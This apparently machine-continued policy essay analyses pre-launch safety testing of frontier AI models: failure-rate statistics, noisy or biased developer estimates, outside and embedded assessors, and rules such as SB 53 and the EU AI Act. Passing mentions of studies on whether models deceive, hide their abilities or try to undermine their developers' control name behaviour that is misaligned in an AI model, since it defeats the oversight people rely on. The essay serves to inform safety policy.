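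In the earlier example, the acceptable failure rate was 0.5%, the true rate was 1%, and a developer with 50 tests launched 61% of the time. Under the cautious bound, that developer can't launch, because even 50 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. A developer with 1,000 tests can launch if it finds at most one failure, whereas before it could launch with up to four. This lowers its chance of launching wrongly from 3% to about 0.05%.

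Acceptable models can also fail such a test. Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials, while a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. A developer whose model is only slightly better than the limit therefore needs many more trials to show that it meets the limit.

The calculation assumes that the developer counts every test it runs. If a model fails 1% of tests and its developer keeps running new sets of 300 until one has no failures, the developer has a 40% chance of getting such a set within ten attempts. The rule should therefore fix the number of tests in advance or require the developer to report all of them.

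Counting failures in tests becomes impractical when the failures are very rare. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million clean tests. With the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues, it would still need at least 150,000. For failures this rare, a developer needs other evidence, for example that the model lacks the skills to cause the harm, and someone has to judge how uncertain that evidence is.

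### If a developer misjudges its own error

The rule also fails if a developer uses the wrong σ. Suppose a developer believes its σ is 1 when it is actually 3, so it launches whenever its estimate is above 1.6. At V* = 0 it launches 29% of the time, instead of 5% with the correct σ, and at V* = −2 it launches 11% of the time instead of 1%.

Bias also weakens the rule, especially for a developer with little noise. If estimates are one unit too optimistic on average, the chance of launching at V* = 0 rises from 5% to 26% for a developer with σ = 1, but only to 9% for one with σ = 3. The first developer has a much smaller margin, so the same bias uses up more of it. A large company with precise but biased tests could therefore satisfy the rule and still make many wrong launches.

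Both problems are reasons for someone other than the developer to set the standard of testing or do some of it.

### Minimum standards and outside testers

A minimum testing standard lowers the largest σ in the group. In the table, four developers have σ = 1 and the standard limits the noise of the fifth:

| Fifth developer's σ | Independent evidence it needs, compared with σ = 3 | Group's chance of a wrong launch at V* = −2, naive rule | Fifth developer's chance of launching at V* = +2, cautious bound |
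|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1× | 32% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.25× | 23% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 4× | 17% | 38% |
| 1 | 9× | 11% | 64% |

The first improvements require the least additional evidence. Slightly more than doubling the fifth developer's evidence removes over 40% of the danger that its extra noise adds.

A standard could also list hazards that every developer must test for, which would reduce the bias from hazards a small team never thought of. But a testing standard alone doesn't specify what a developer must do with the results. It also works badly if developers meet it with easy tests, or if the list of hazards falls behind the models' abilities.

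Outside testers can supply evidence that a small team can't produce itself. If a tester with σ = 1 assesses the noisy developer's model, and the developer combines the two estimates optimally, the result has a σ of 0.95, with almost all of that precision coming from the tester. An independent tester also has less reason than the developer to hope for a reassuring answer.

The drawback is that developers who use the same tester share its errors. If all five rely entirely on one tester with σ = 1, the chance of a wrong launch at V* = −2 is 2%, but all five make the mistake together. If the tester's methods also make every launch look one unit better than it is, the chance rises to 16%. A second tester helps if it makes different mistakes. Averaging the estimates of two unbiased testers with independent errors reduces the chance from 2% to 0.2%.

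An outside tester also needs access early enough. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. They also reveal little about how a company monitors its models or responds when one misbehaves. Apollo Research would gain work from wider access, but the Hugging Face case supports its point.

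### What existing rules require

The main rules and agreements differ in whom they cover and in how much evidence they demand:

| Rule | Late entrants | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Partly covered, depending on computing power and revenue | Disclose risk assessments |
| EU AI Act | Covered if they offer a large enough model in the EU | Evaluate models and reduce serious risks |
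| White House accord | Covered only if they signed | Hire an auditor to check internal controls |
| Embedded assessors | Not covered so far | Give outsiders access to internal evidence |

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer of such a model must publish basic facts, such as its release date and intended uses. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments. Only these larger developers can be fined, by up to $1 million per violation.

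A late entrant with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a model as capable as the leaders' without publishing any assessment of catastrophic risk. A fast follower that reached the same capability with less computing power could fall outside the law entirely. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it found that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be needed.

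SB 53 sets no safety standard that a model must meet before launch, even for the largest companies. A company must describe how it assesses risks, but it chooses its own thresholds. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An honest estimate that was too low because a small set of tests happened to find no problems might well qualify for this exception.

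However, the law requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If a company wrote a cautious bound into that framework, the state could fine it for ignoring the bound, at least until the company changed the framework.

Disclosure can also reduce noise indirectly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that reports under California's SB 53 are public, whereas the EU AI Act requires disclosure to regulators. A small developer can therefore read the California reports to learn which dangers its larger rivals tested for, and check its own model for them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policies. The law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

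The EU AI Act goes further. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 normally applies its strictest duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, whatever the provider's revenue or home country. Providers must evaluate these models and reduce the most serious risks. The Act therefore requires evidence from many late entrants, but it doesn't set the level of confidence a provider must reach before launch.

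In the United States, federal measures are mostly voluntary. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The accord has four layers of oversight, which are internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no new regulatory requirements. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

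The companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. But according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire its auditor on time and still launch a model before the auditor had learned anything. The auditors are also meant to assess whether the controls work, which is different from deciding whether a particular launch is safe enough.

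xAI, which got a D− for risk assessment, signed the accord, but the four companies that got an F (Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek) did not.

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). An executive order in June set up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, which Newsday (2026) describes as voluntary. PPC Land (2026) reports that the order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. A developer with thin evidence can therefore decline the tests and still launch.

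### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. This gives METR a chance to find errors in evidence that Anthropic can't publish.

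OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This could reveal a bias in the tests that repeating them would not remove. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the group may publicly explain the limits of its work, which will help outsiders judge how much to trust a reassuring result.

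OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot falls short of the promise, though he welcomed the choice of assessors.

METR works at both companies, so it could compare their risks on the same scale, but it could also overlook the same risks at both.

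These assessors are going to companies that already had some of the highest risk-assessment grades. Whether that is the best use of them depends on how noisy the leaders' estimates are. If four leaders have σ = 1 and a late entrant has σ = 3, halving the leaders' noise lowers the chance of a wrong launch at V* = −2 from 32% to 25%, while halving the late entrant's noise lowers it to 17%. But if the leaders have σ = 2, which METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence makes plausible, halving their noise lowers the chance from 63% to 32%, while halving the late entrant's lowers it only to 54%. The arrangements may do a lot of good even though they don't cover the developers with the thinnest published evidence.

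### Would strict rules protect large companies?

The main objection to stricter rules is that they would entrench the companies that can most easily afford them. A set of 3,000 tests costs a small developer about as much as a large one. If a full testing programme cost $20 million, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company earning $10 billion, but 20% at one earning $100 million. The cautious bound adds to this disadvantage by delaying the launch of less-tested models.

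Large companies also have a commercial interest in such rules. The headline of Stokel-Walker's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) links the timing of the big American companies' risk warnings to their loss of commercial advantage to cheaper open-weight models from China. Mistral's chief executive has made a similar complaint about warnings of existential risk. This commercial interest is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the tests, though it doesn't show that the rules are wrong.

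California's legislators first added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 to avoid over-burdening smaller startups, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They then raised it to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, among other changes made in response to opponents, according to a later Assembly analysis. These changes exempted smaller developers from the risk assessments and removed the bill's strongest requirement for outside evidence from large ones.

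Shared testing facilities could lower the cost without an exemption. If ten small developers shared the hypothetical $20 million programme, each would pay $2 million, plus the cost of running the tests on its own model. A facility that reduced a small developer's σ from 3 to 1 would also give it the same chance as a well-informed rival, 64%, of making a launch worth +2. The cautious bound penalises missing evidence, so a small company that can get good evidence elsewhere is at no disadvantage.

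SB 53 offers a possible start: it would set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. The plan is due by January 1, 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Even with more computing power, small developers would still need specialists who can design a test for biological weapons risk or recognise a model that is hiding its abilities.

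A shared facility would also spread its errors to every developer that used it, and small developers would have few tests of their own to reveal them. The facility could limit this danger by having two teams design tests separately and publishing how often their conclusions differed.
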